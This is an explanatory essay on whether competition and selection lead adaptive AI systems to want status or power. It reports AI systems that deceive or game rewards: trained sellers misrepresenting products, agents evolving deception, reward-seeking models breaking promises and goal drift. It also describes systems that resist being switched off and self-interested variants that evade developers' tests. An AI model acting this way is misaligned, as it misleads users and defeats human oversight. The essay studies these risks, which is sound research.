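# Whether competition for status and power shapes the goals of adaptive AI systems

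## What status, power, goals and adaptation mean here

Many artificial intelligence systems improve through competition. A game-playing program plays against copies of itself, two versions of a chatbot answer the same question and a judge keeps the better answer, and a company drops the model that sells less. In animals, a long history of competition is associated with drives for rank and for control over others, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems will develop similar drives. Some think that intelligence and rivalry go together, so adaptive systems will come to want status or power. Others attribute those drives to the particular history of animals, or think that developers can train systems to succeed by helping one another. The answer matters for safety because a system that wants power for itself poses a different hazard from one that competes hard when told to.

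In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated a small market. A language model (a program that learns to predict and produce text) read a product description and wrote two competing sales pitches, and twenty simulated customers, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the seller further, using only the pitch that most customers preferred. In one version of the training, the seller also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. Before training, the pitch for a Garmin watch case didn't mention the material. After the version that included predicting customers' thoughts, it advertised "soft and flexible silicone", though the product description doesn't mention silicone. Such cases were rare, but for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models in the experiment, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.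 Human readers preferred the trained Llama model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The trained seller's goal may be to beat the rival pitch. It may instead be to make sales, in which case the seller would write the same way without a rival. Or the seller may have no goal and have only learned a habit of naming a pleasant material, since pitches that do so tend to win.

Sellers' habit of exaggerating may predate the competition. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave seller agents on five commercial models a one-sentence instruction to get their tool chosen more often. The agents received no training and kept no memory from one round to the next. Sellers on all five models came to advertise data that their tools return less than half the time. How much they exaggerated depended heavily on the model. On the Amazon market, sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash ended with 4.7 claims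 per description that their own evidence contradicted, while sellers on the other four models ended with at most 0.8. All the sellers had the same incentive, so much of the difference must come from the models themselves.

### Status and power

Status is an agent's rank in the eyes of others, which affects how they treat it. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, separate two forms of it. Dominance is rank held by force or threat, while prestige is rank that others freely grant to those they admire or want to learn from. On their theory, natural selection favoured people who copied the most successful, and who flattered and deferred to them in order to stay close and copy them better. They also argued, as *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* recounts, that dominance is common across social animals but prestige is unique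 to humans, because no other species relies so heavily on social learning. According to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, dominance and prestige are largely independent ways for a person to gain rank.

These definitions don't depend on what the high-ranking agent wants, so an agent could hold high rank without aiming at it. A chatbot that people consult because its answers are good has something like prestige. A bargaining program that gets its way because others have learned it never backs down has dominance.

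Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, including by controlling resources or other agents. Psychologists often use the word more narrowly. *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*, a comparison of children with other primates, quotes a definition of power as control over others' outcomes by granting or withholding what they value. The wider sense suits AI better because it covers an agent with nobody around it. For example, a machine alone on a distant planet with abundant energy and spare computers would have a good deal of power but no status.

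### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. A robot whose only final goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches it off, so staying on becomes an instrumental goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, represents final goals as a ranking of outcomes, and instrumental reason as choosing the plan with the best expected result on that ranking. An agent can therefore choose a plan because it brings power, even if power is not part of its ranking. The thesis of instrumental convergence holds more generally that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, including power.

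Competitive behaviour, power sought as a means, and power or status wanted for its own sake therefore need to be distinguished, because they look alike from outside. Suppose someone offers the seller every customer in the market, on condition that its rival gets the higher public rating. A seller whose final goal is sales should accept, while one whose final goal is to outrank the rival should refuse. A seller that acts from habit has no particular reason to do either.

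Training can lead an AI system to treat a means like an end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a maze where keys open chests and only opened chests earn reward. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent still routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless. If training can have the same effect with power, then an argument that AI systems will seek power only as a means does not rule out systems that keep seeking it when it no longer helps.

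### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

However long we watch the seller, we cannot infer its goal from its behaviour without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their proof, π is the agent's complete pattern of behaviour, R is its goal (a reward function), and p is a planner, the procedure that turns goals into behaviour. Observers see π and want to recover R from the equation p(R) = π. But for every π and every R, some planner satisfies the equation, because a planner can output π whatever its input.

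That planner is contrived, but a more troubling one exists. The planner −p does with any goal what p would do with the opposite goal, so −p given −R produces exactly the behaviour that p produces given R. For example, a skilled seller that wants to win writes the same pitches as a seller that wants to lose but always acts against its own goal. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the reversed pair of planner and goal is about as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd pairs are simpler than both. The observer therefore has to assume something about how well the agent plans.

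Even if we assume the seller is competent, several goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. During training, going right had always led to the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result, so the ambiguity is sometimes easy to remove if developers know which two goals they need to distinguish.

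Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, list the kinds of motivation that reward could favour equally. A system might aim at reward itself, or at something close to it in the chain of causes. It might have a quite different long-term goal and play along to keep its influence. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower aims and habits that together happen to score well. They use "motivation" to mean a pattern inside the system that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. This is a model of behaviour, and they do not suppose that anything in the network resembles a felt desire. The word "want" need not mean more than that when applied to an AI system.

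When observation is not enough, researchers can change what a system believes and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this method to study reward-seeking, which means aiming at whatever the training process scores highly rather than at what developers or users want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. From invented documents, one copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, and the other learned that it rewards honesty. In a test where finishing the task meant breaking a promise, the first copy of a late version broke it 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The method can detect a dependence on the grader that ordinary scores would not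 show. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot determine whether the grader's approval is a final goal or a means to something else.

### How systems adapt, and which changes reach their goals

An adaptive system changes in response to feedback. In training by reward, an algorithm adjusts the system's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. El and Zou's seller adapted in this way. Customers picked among its outputs, and training on the outputs they chose altered a single model's weights. Because the weights hold whatever lasting aims a system has, training can change final goals as well as skills.

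In selection, developers or a market copy some versions of a system and discard others because of their traits. Exact copying changes the mix of goals in the population but not any individual's goals. New goals arise when the copies vary. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that learned from the game's reward plus an inner reward based on how well all the players were doing. The inner reward stayed fixed while an agent learned, but selection changed it across the population. In one arrangement, the agents' policies competed on individual returns while the inner rewards competed on the whole group's return, and this produced cooperation. Selection can therefore change what agents respond to, and its effect depends heavily on whose success determines what gets copied.

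The remaining way a system can adapt is by learning in use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) lists four parts of a deployed agent that can change with experience: the model itself, its memory, its tools and its workflow. Changes to the last three don't alter the model's weights. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues let agents bid for contracts, reflect on the outcome and rewrite their own instructions, and the agents moved towards deception. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the experiment can't show that because each agent revised its instructions only once.

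The text an agent reads during use can change the goal it acts on, not only its tactics. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told models to maximise profit in a simulated hedge fund, but also gave them messages urging them to cut emissions instead. The newer models kept pursuing profit for all 30 steps. But when they took over the records of a weaker model that had already drifted from that goal, several drifted too, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Such a shift lasts only as long as the text or memory that carries it, unless the system also updates its weights. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, predicts that motives will change more during use as systems gain better memory and more control over their own learning.

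All three ways of adapting can alter goals. Training changes one system's lasting dispositions, selection changes which dispositions are common, and learning during use changes what an agent is currently pursuing.

### Three kinds of game

The amount of rivalry in a setting depends on its payoffs. In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. Two sellers competing for one customer are in such a game if we count only the sellers, but a customer who buys a misdescribed product can lose whichever seller wins. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff, as when two robots both score a point if a parcel arrives. Most of social life is a mixed-motive game, where interests partly agree and partly conflict.

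The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects). The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 if they had cooperated.

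The one difference in Chicken is that mutual aggression is the worst outcome for everyone. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) uses these payoffs.

| | B plays dove | B plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| A plays dove | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| A plays hawk | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

In the hawk-dove game, each player does best by playing the opposite of the other's move, so in both stable outcomes one player plays hawk and the other plays dove. Rachum and colleagues define dominance in these terms, saying that one agent dominates another if it plays hawk much more often when the two meet. They trained groups of six agents on these payoffs alone, with no reward for rank, and hierarchies still formed, so the existence of a hierarchy doesn't prove that its members want status.

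The snowdrift game ranks outcomes in the same order as Chicken, with shovelling in the place of dove. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Clearing it is worth *b* to each driver and takes labour valued at *c*, with *b* greater than *c*. A driver who waits while the other shovels gets *b*. If they share the work, each gets *b* − *c*/2. A driver who shovels alone gets *b* − *c*, and if nobody shovels, both get nothing.

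### Four routes and five views

Competition could shape an AI's goals in four ways. The most direct is training against rivals, where reward depends on beating someone and training strengthens whatever led to the win. The second is selection among systems, which happens when users and companies keep some models and abandon others, even if training involves no contest. The third is reasoning about means, in which an agent with an innocent goal may work out that rivals stand in its way and that power would help. The fourth is imitation of human text, which is full of people competing for rank. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that early training on such text makes human concepts more likely to shape an AI's motives, but grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

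Five views divide the field:

- Social rivalry is what produces high intelligence, in animals and in machines, so the drive to compete comes along with the ability.
- Competition among AI systems, and among the companies that build them, will select for systems that look after their own interests.
- Power helps with almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to seek it whether or not they have ever had a rival.
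- A drive for dominance is a separate piece of animal psychology, which intelligence neither requires nor creates.
- Developers can optimise systems for joint results, so that helping others is how a system succeeds.

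## The view that social rivalry produces intelligence, in animals and machines

The view that social rivalry produces intelligence began as an attempt to explain why apes can solve laboratory problems that require reasoning when they seem to have little use for reasoning in the wild. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) recalled two months of watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where food was plentiful, predators were few and the animals did little but eat, sleep and play. Natural selection rarely preserves an ability that takes many resources to maintain and brings no benefit, so something in an ape's life must make intelligence useful.

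Humphrey doubted that finding food and using tools were enough to explain the intelligence of apes, because apes seem to learn their techniques by trial and error or by copying. Chimpanzees, for example, fish for termites by pushing probes into the mound. A researcher who tried this himself found no way to work out in advance which probe to use or how to move it, and had to practise or imitate an experienced chimpanzee. Intelligence also helps with practical problems only up to a point, because an animal that can already get the termites out reliably gains little from being cleverer.

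Humphrey thought that companions pose a harder problem than the physical environment. Robinson Crusoe's life alone on his island was difficult, but it became much more complicated when Man Friday arrived, because Friday could react to him. A social animal, like a chess player, has to consider how others might respond to each of its moves, and they may change tactics or even goals along the way. Members of a group also benefit from both keeping it together and outmanoeuvring one another, so they have to judge how far they can compete without breaking it up.

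### How the feedback loop runs

Humphrey argued that this kind of problem gets harder as animals get better at solving it. He called the process a ratchet, and it works as follows:

1. Some individuals handle their companions better than others do, partly because of inherited differences in intelligence.
2. Those individuals get more of what is scarce, such as food and mates, and leave more offspring.
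3. The next generation is therefore cleverer on average.
4. Its members face cleverer companions, so a level of skill that used to win no longer does.
5. Individuals who are cleverer still now have the advantage, and the cycle repeats.

The loop keeps going because success depends on relative rather than absolute ability, as Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005), in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, emphasise. A small model makes the point exact. Let *x* be an individual's ability and *m* the average ability in its group. Let *b* be the gain in offspring from each unit of advantage over the average, and *c*(*x*) the cost of growing and feeding a brain of that ability. Apart from a constant, the individual's reproductive success is

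*w* = *b*(*x* − *m*) − *c*(*x*).

A little more ability changes *w* at the rate *b* − *c*′(*x*), where *c*′(*x*) is how much the next unit takes away from *w*. This rate doesn't depend on the average *m*, so extra ability helps as much in a brilliant group as in a dull one, until the next unit takes away as much as it adds. With termites, by contrast, the benefit levels off and extra ability soon adds almost nothing. The race can also be wasteful. If everyone reaches the same higher level, then *x* = *m* and nobody has an advantage, but everyone bears the burden of a larger brain.

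Humphrey expected the time spent on social life to limit how complex societies could become. An animal that socialises all morning has to be at least twice as productive in the afternoon, so he thought complex societies would evolve only where better technique makes work much more productive. He also expected that social disputes would eventually take too long to be worth winning.

This does not explain why humans went so much further than other social animals, since our ancestors' groups were probably no larger than those of other apes. The biologist Richard Alexander proposed that early humans grew so good at coping with predators and scarcity that they became, in a phrase Flinn and colleagues quote, "their own principal hostile force of nature". They competed largely in coalitions, so winning required empathy and an understanding of allies' minds as well as cunning. Flinn and colleagues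 argue that unusually little stopped this competition from escalating. A male guppy with a bigger, brighter tail attracts more predators as well as more mates, whereas a larger and better-organised human alliance was likely to do better against both its surroundings and its rivals.

### Which versions concern rank

The psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten popularised these ideas in a 1988 book under the name "Machiavellian intelligence". Whiten and Byrne (1997), in *Machiavellian intelligence*, concede that the 1988 book contained no single clear definition, and say the label covers a cluster of hypotheses. The hypotheses differ on what intelligence evolved to do, and only some of them have much to do with rank.

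In the narrowest version of this view, intelligence evolved to outwit rivals. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, describes a young monkey that sees an adult with good food and screams. The youngster's mother, who outranks the adult, drives it away, which leaves the food for the youngster. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, object that this version can't explain why primates live in close groups. If companions mainly exploited one another, they would do better to leave. Animals that gather in loose herds on rich pasture have plenty of neighbours to exploit, yet they haven't evolved large brains or Machiavellian habits.

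Dunbar and Shultz prefer a version of this view in which intelligence helps animals maintain relationships. Primates live in groups as a defence against predators, and a group survives only if its members coordinate. When some need to keep feeding and others want to rest, some must give way or the group drifts apart. Members also have to know who is related to whom and who has helped whom. Byrne includes relative rank among the things they must remember, but an animal can keep track of rank without trying to raise its own.

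In a third version, intelligence is a tool for learning from others, and rank matters mainly as prestige. This version has its own feedback loop, because better learners accumulate more knowledge, and a larger stock of knowledge makes good learning more valuable.

In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021) tested whether 280 children aged about three to seven would use their social skills to outwit others or to learn from them. Each child watched two adults play a game and then replaced one of them. The child divided four stickers between two baskets, and the remaining adult chose a basket. Against someone who takes the fuller basket, the best division is two and two. But the children tended to copy the division they had seen, even after four rounds and even when copying sometimes lost them stickers. Those who were better at understanding other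 minds copied fewer pointless gestures, such as tapping each sticker twice, but were no better at winning stickers. Baimel and colleagues take this as evidence that social skills evolved for learning from others. The result is suggestive, but how young children in Vancouver use these skills is only indirect evidence of why the skills evolved.

So intelligence could have an entirely social origin without having evolved for climbing a hierarchy. The view that it evolved for outwitting others comes closest to tying it to hierarchy, but even then animals may have been competing for food or mates rather than for rank itself.

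### Why a lone learner runs out of problems

A similar argument applies to machines. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an imaginary one-player version of the board game Go. The player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a learner that has found it has nothing more to learn from the game. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, White's stones get in the way, Black has to find a way round them, and White has to respond to that. The result is real Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

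Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind worried that a system that learns alone gets only as clever as its environment requires, so researchers have to keep building harder environments by hand. They call this "the problem problem". Interacting learners can ease it, because each one's progress changes the task the others face. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum, and they cite Humphrey's theory as an example from human evolution.

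Self-play, in which a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, is the simplest way to give an AI system a rival. The opponent is always about as good as the learner. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a beginner that trained only against a grandmaster would never win, and so would never learn which of its moves were good. Through self-play, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences known to human Go experts, then dropped some of them for new variations.

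Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues add a reason to expect more training of this kind. A model that learns from a fixed body of text is limited by what the text contains. Even a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, an early step towards quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. They argue that progress will increasingly depend on systems that generate new data, and that evolution generated it through interaction among agents. If they are right, developers who want more capable systems will have a lasting reason to put them in social settings, many of which are competitive.

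However, Leibo and colleagues think that cooperation also generates problems. Suppose herders share a pasture and each is tempted to graze too many animals. They can agree to punish anyone who does, but punishing takes effort, and each would rather leave it to the others. If they hire a watchman, someone has to check that he does his job. Solving one problem of cooperation creates another, so a series of ever harder challenges can arise without anyone trying to outdo the others.

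### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in the best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. For the first 40% of each round, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned reward. After that, hiders earned +1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while seekers earned the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty for going too far outside the play area, so nothing in it encouraged agents to touch the boxes or ramps.

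At first, the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders learned to push boxes together and lock them into a shelter. After another 75 million rounds, the seekers learned to bring a ramp and jump in. Ten million rounds later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelter.

The researchers expected the contest to end at this point. But after 380 million rounds in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

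Locking the ramps away is a small example of power, since the hiders controlled a resource and denied it to their rivals. The timing suggests that they did this as a means of staying hidden, because they began only after the seekers had started using ramps. Cooperation also played a part. Teammates shared a reward, and while preparing against box-riding, teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

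Baker and colleagues compared competition with rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agents rewarded for exploring moved the boxes a lot only when the researchers told them to explore the boxes' positions specifically, whereas competing agents had a reason to use the boxes without that hint. But hide-and-seek did not produce much general intelligence. Agents first trained on it did better than both comparison groups on three of five other tasks in the same world, and the differences were small. Baker and colleagues also thought the game was unlikely to produce a seventh strategy unless it was changed.

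### Where the arms race stalls

Competition can lead players back to challenges they have already faced. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns to answer rock with paper gives the opponent a reason to play scissors, which makes rock useful again. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report a similar pattern in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. As the players become more skilled, they narrow their play to a few strategies that beat one another in a circle, and they stop meeting anything new. The researchers conclude that innovation can keep building on itself only outside such games, where agents can also form relationships and learn from each other.

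In a game as large as Go, a system may improve for a long time before it starts cycling through old strategies. Developers can also delay the cycling by training the system against many of its older versions, so that it doesn't forget how to beat them. Still, this limit is a problem for the view that rivalry alone drives intelligence upwards, because a two-player zero-sum game is pure rivalry.

*SPIRAL* (2025) reports that language models trained by self-play on zero-sum language games gained reasoning skills that carried over to other tasks. Self-play kept producing improvements, while training against a fixed opponent failed. *GameSmith* (2026) addresses how to scale this kind of training with synthesised games.

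Another kind of self-play replaces the game with tasks that a proposer writes and a solver attempts. Such training often collapses, and Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Survive or Collapse* by varying the reward and the filter that decides which tasks enter the training pool. A strict filter kept training stable under every reward they tried, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, none of these rewards prevented collapse. When the solver was rewarded for self-agreement, giving the proposer access to correct answers even made collapse faster.

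Lack of variety is another difficulty. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that the proposer's questions stop becoming more varied early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. The suggested reason is that questions in ordinary language have no check comparable to the rules of a game. *R-Diverse* (2026) likewise identifies questions that only appear varied as a key cause of collapse.

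Together, these results suggest that a learner needs a steady supply of new, checkable problems of about the right difficulty. A rival is a convenient source because a better opponent poses a harder problem and the rules determine who won. But a problem generator with a good filter can provide some of the same benefit without giving the learner anyone to outrank.

### From the ability to a desire for rank

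Even if rivalry did build intelligence, it would not follow that intelligent agents want rank. The argument needs a further premise, which is the second line here:

1. Rivalry builds high intelligence.
2. When rivalry builds intelligence, it also makes the agent want rank for its own sake, and an agent cannot have the intelligence without the desire.
3. So highly intelligent agents, including machines, want rank for its own sake.

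The first line is too strong if it means that rivalry alone explains intelligence. Byrne, who helped to name the hypothesis, writes that it is no longer tenable as a complete explanation of differences in animal intelligence, and the evidence from brain size is disputed. But the conclusion depends mostly on the second line, which neither Humphrey nor Leibo and colleagues defend.

There is a serious case for this view. An animal that could outwit its rivals but didn't care to would gain nothing from the ability. Selection would therefore favour the ability together with a motive for using it, and after many generations the two might be hard to separate. A defender can add that gentler motives serve the same end. People admire competence and generosity, and admiration brings influence, so on this account even a sincere wish to be useful survived because it led to power.

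This confuses why a motive spread with what the animal wants. Byrne distinguishes the two, saying that the ultimate benefits of social intelligence are selfish but the immediate means may be altruistic. A monkey may groom a companion because it likes the companion, even if grooming spread because companions help in fights. The same distinction applies to the small model above, which includes an individual's ability and the group's average but not what the individual wants. Any motive would suffice if it led the individual to use its ability well enough.

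Some of those motives differ greatly from a desire for rank. *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution* (2022), which extends Alexander's model, argues that people choose partners who are honest, reliable and generous, and that this choice can produce its own runaway process. Humphrey thought his comparison with chess failed here, because a good chess player plays only to win, while social animals also feel sympathy, which makes another's goals partly their own.

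Humphrey believed that our social past had left us with a habit of treating things as if we could bargain with them. People pray for better weather, and a gambler who keeps losing on red keeps betting on it, as though the wheel might relent. An ability can therefore carry traces of its origin, but we need evidence to know which ones. The social origin of intelligence doesn't by itself show that a desire for rank comes with it.

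For machines, the details of training also matter. In the main hide-and-seek experiments, all the agents used the same network, both those locking the ramps away and those trying to reach them, so training did not favor a lasting preference for one team. The network could have learned the goal of winning for whichever side it was on. Baker and colleagues found that agents with separate networks went through the same six stages, though they needed more experience. Those agents could possibly develop a lasting preference for their own side.

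The missing premise is more plausible where rank lasts and brings many kinds of benefit. A primate's standing can affect its access to food, mates and allies for years, so a general desire to rise could help it even in situations its ancestors never faced. In hide-and-seek, winning one round brings no advantage in the next. AI agents that kept their reputations and dealt with the same rivals repeatedly would be much more like primates in this respect.

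## The view that competition among AI systems selects for self-interest

An AI system could come to put itself first without ever having played against a rival, if systems that do so spread faster than systems that don't. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for expecting this in 2023. His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others, so natural selection acts on them.
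2. Competition between companies, and between militaries, largely decides which versions spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. So the systems that last will tend to put themselves first and gain power, at people's expense.

### The conditions for natural selection

The first step uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must multiply faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions do not require genes, and Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Google's Chrome spread because people preferred it, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the technology underlying Chrome.

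AI systems meet the conditions fairly easily. Companies adapt the same model to different jobs, which produces variation. Developers start from earlier versions, reuse their data and designs, or train new models to imitate old ones, so traits carry over. Customers also use some models more than others. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reject Hendrycks's conclusion in *The Selfish Machine?* but accept that AI systems meet these conditions.

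The conditions guarantee that selection favours something, but not that it favours selfishness. The Price equation, to which Hendrycks appeals, shows what else the argument needs. Let *z* be 1 for a copy that has some trait and 0 for a copy that lacks it, and let *w* be the number of successors a copy leaves. If *Z* is the share of copies with the trait and *W* is the average of *w*, then from one round to the next

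Δ*Z* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)] / *W*.

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if copies with the trait leave more successors than copies without it. The other term is the average difference between each copy and its successors, weighted by how many successors the copy leaves. So a selfish trait spreads if it helps a system multiply, unless something removes the trait between one version and the next.

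### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an individual spread its own traits at others' expense, whether or not the individual intends this. For example, a male lion that kills a rival's cubs makes their mother ready to mate sooner, so he has more cubs of his own. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would soon die out.

He expects competition between firms to have a similar effect. Suppose one firm tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The competitor's agent has all the same options and more, so it will sometimes do better, and other firms will copy it. Checking an agent's work takes time, so managers who have seen no mistakes for months will stop checking. They will also find it harder to drop a system that has become entangled with daily operations than one that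 stands alone, so systems that are hard to switch off tend to last longer.

Hendrycks thinks competition has already eroded safety in this way. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to neural networks, which perform better but are much harder to understand. He also expects AIs to evolve quickly, because developers can produce a new version of a program far sooner than humans can raise a child.

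Hendrycks's definition of selfishness makes the third step easier to accept but the fourth harder to justify. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, even if it doesn't intend to. By that standard, a cheap translation program is selfish if it spreads and translators lose work, even if it has no aims. A system can also be hard to remove without wanting power, because its customers built their business around it. To conclude that surviving systems will want power, we need a reason to think that wanting power helps them spread, beyond the benefits of being cheap or useful.

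One such reason, from Hendrycks, is that owners may prefer agents that seek resources and influence, because an agent with more of both can do more for its owner. This would favour agents that seek power as a means to other goals. He also imagines AIs that can rewrite their own values. Those that valued only their own spread, as an end in itself, would gain ground on the rest, and the population would fill with what he calls fitness maximisers. This part of the argument is the most speculative, because it assumes that AIs already control what they and their successors value.

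### Why kinship and reciprocity might not protect people

Natural selection also produced vampire bats that feed hungry companions and insects that die for their colony, so selection does not always reward selfish behaviour. Hendrycks reviews the main explanations for such cases and doubts that the same mechanisms would lead AIs to treat people well.

Animals often help relatives because relatives carry many of the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the helper and the recipient are related, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the loss to the helper. For full siblings *r* is a half, so helping spreads if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Between an AI and a person *r* is about zero, so no benefit is large enough to meet this condition. Two copies of one model are almost perfectly related,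 so kin selection would tend to make AIs favour one another over people.

Reciprocity does not require kinship. An agent may help a stranger if the stranger is likely enough to return the favour, or if others will reward a reputation for helpfulness. But the stranger must have something useful to offer in return. Hendrycks thinks AIs may reciprocate with people while the two are about equally capable, and then stop once people have little to offer them, much as humans cooperate constantly with one another but rarely with ravens.

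Competition between groups can also favour cooperation within them, but that cooperation protects only their members. If groups of AIs do better without people, the same competition would favour groups that exclude them. Hendrycks puts more hope in safeguards that people design, such as better training objectives, something like a conscience inside the system, and institutions that restrain competition.

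These are good reasons not to rely on kinship or reciprocity, but they matter less if people decide which systems leave successors. Gentleness helped dogs' ancestors to breed because people preferred gentle dogs, even though dogs are not our relatives and need not have calculated that we would return their favours.

### An illustration

How much does it matter if developers select against self-interest? The numbers here are invented and serve only to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose that 1% of the copies of an AI system are a self-interested variant, which multiplies 5% faster than the rest in each round of copying. For every variant there are 99 ordinary copies. That ratio moves in the variant's favour by a factor of 1.05 per round, so the variant makes up half of all copies when

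1.05ⁿ = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94.

After another 94 rounds its share is about 99%. A small advantage is enough if nobody interferes.

Suppose developers detect and remove 10% of the variant's copies each round. Its factor falls to 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, so its share shrinks. The break-even removal rate is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%, so the outcome is quite sensitive to how many copies developers catch.

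| Variant copies removed each round | Factor per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | Half of all copies after about 94 rounds |
| 4% | 1.008 | Half of all copies after about 577 rounds |
| 10% | 0.945 | About 1 copy in 20,000 after 94 rounds |

The table assumes that all the variant's copies are equally easy to catch. If some can pass the developers' tests, removing the rest favours them. Suppose one in a hundred of the self-interested copies is undetectable and passes this on. These copies start at 0.01% of the population and still grow by 5% a round, so they reach half after about 189 rounds. Removing 10% of the others only doubles the time. To prevent the takeover, developers would have to improve their tests as the rounds go on, or change the training so that successors lose the trait.

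### Wild selection and breeding

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that selection acts on AI, he uses the term for any process that meets Lewontin's conditions. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection, where no intelligent agent decides which individuals reproduce. Breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but its results depend on what the breeder wants.

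Dogs are their main example. People bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked humans. This severe selection favoured traits close to the opposite of selfishness. In terms of the Price equation, aggression covaried negatively with reproduction.

On their account, an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Current AI systems are domesticated in this sense, since people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

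AI development also differs from wild evolution in where variation comes from. Mutations in animals arise regardless of whether they help, while engineers make changes because they expect certain effects, and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Companies borrow improvements from competitors, so a new model can inherit from many lines at once. Boudry and Friederich argue that this mixing of lines further weakens the comparison with animal evolution, but they consider the breeder's choice of what to keep more important than the source of the variation.

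They don't claim that a domesticated system is safe. Some breeders selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could do the same with weapons. Such a weapon might be extremely dangerous without wanting power for itself, because its designers selected it to destroy targets on command.

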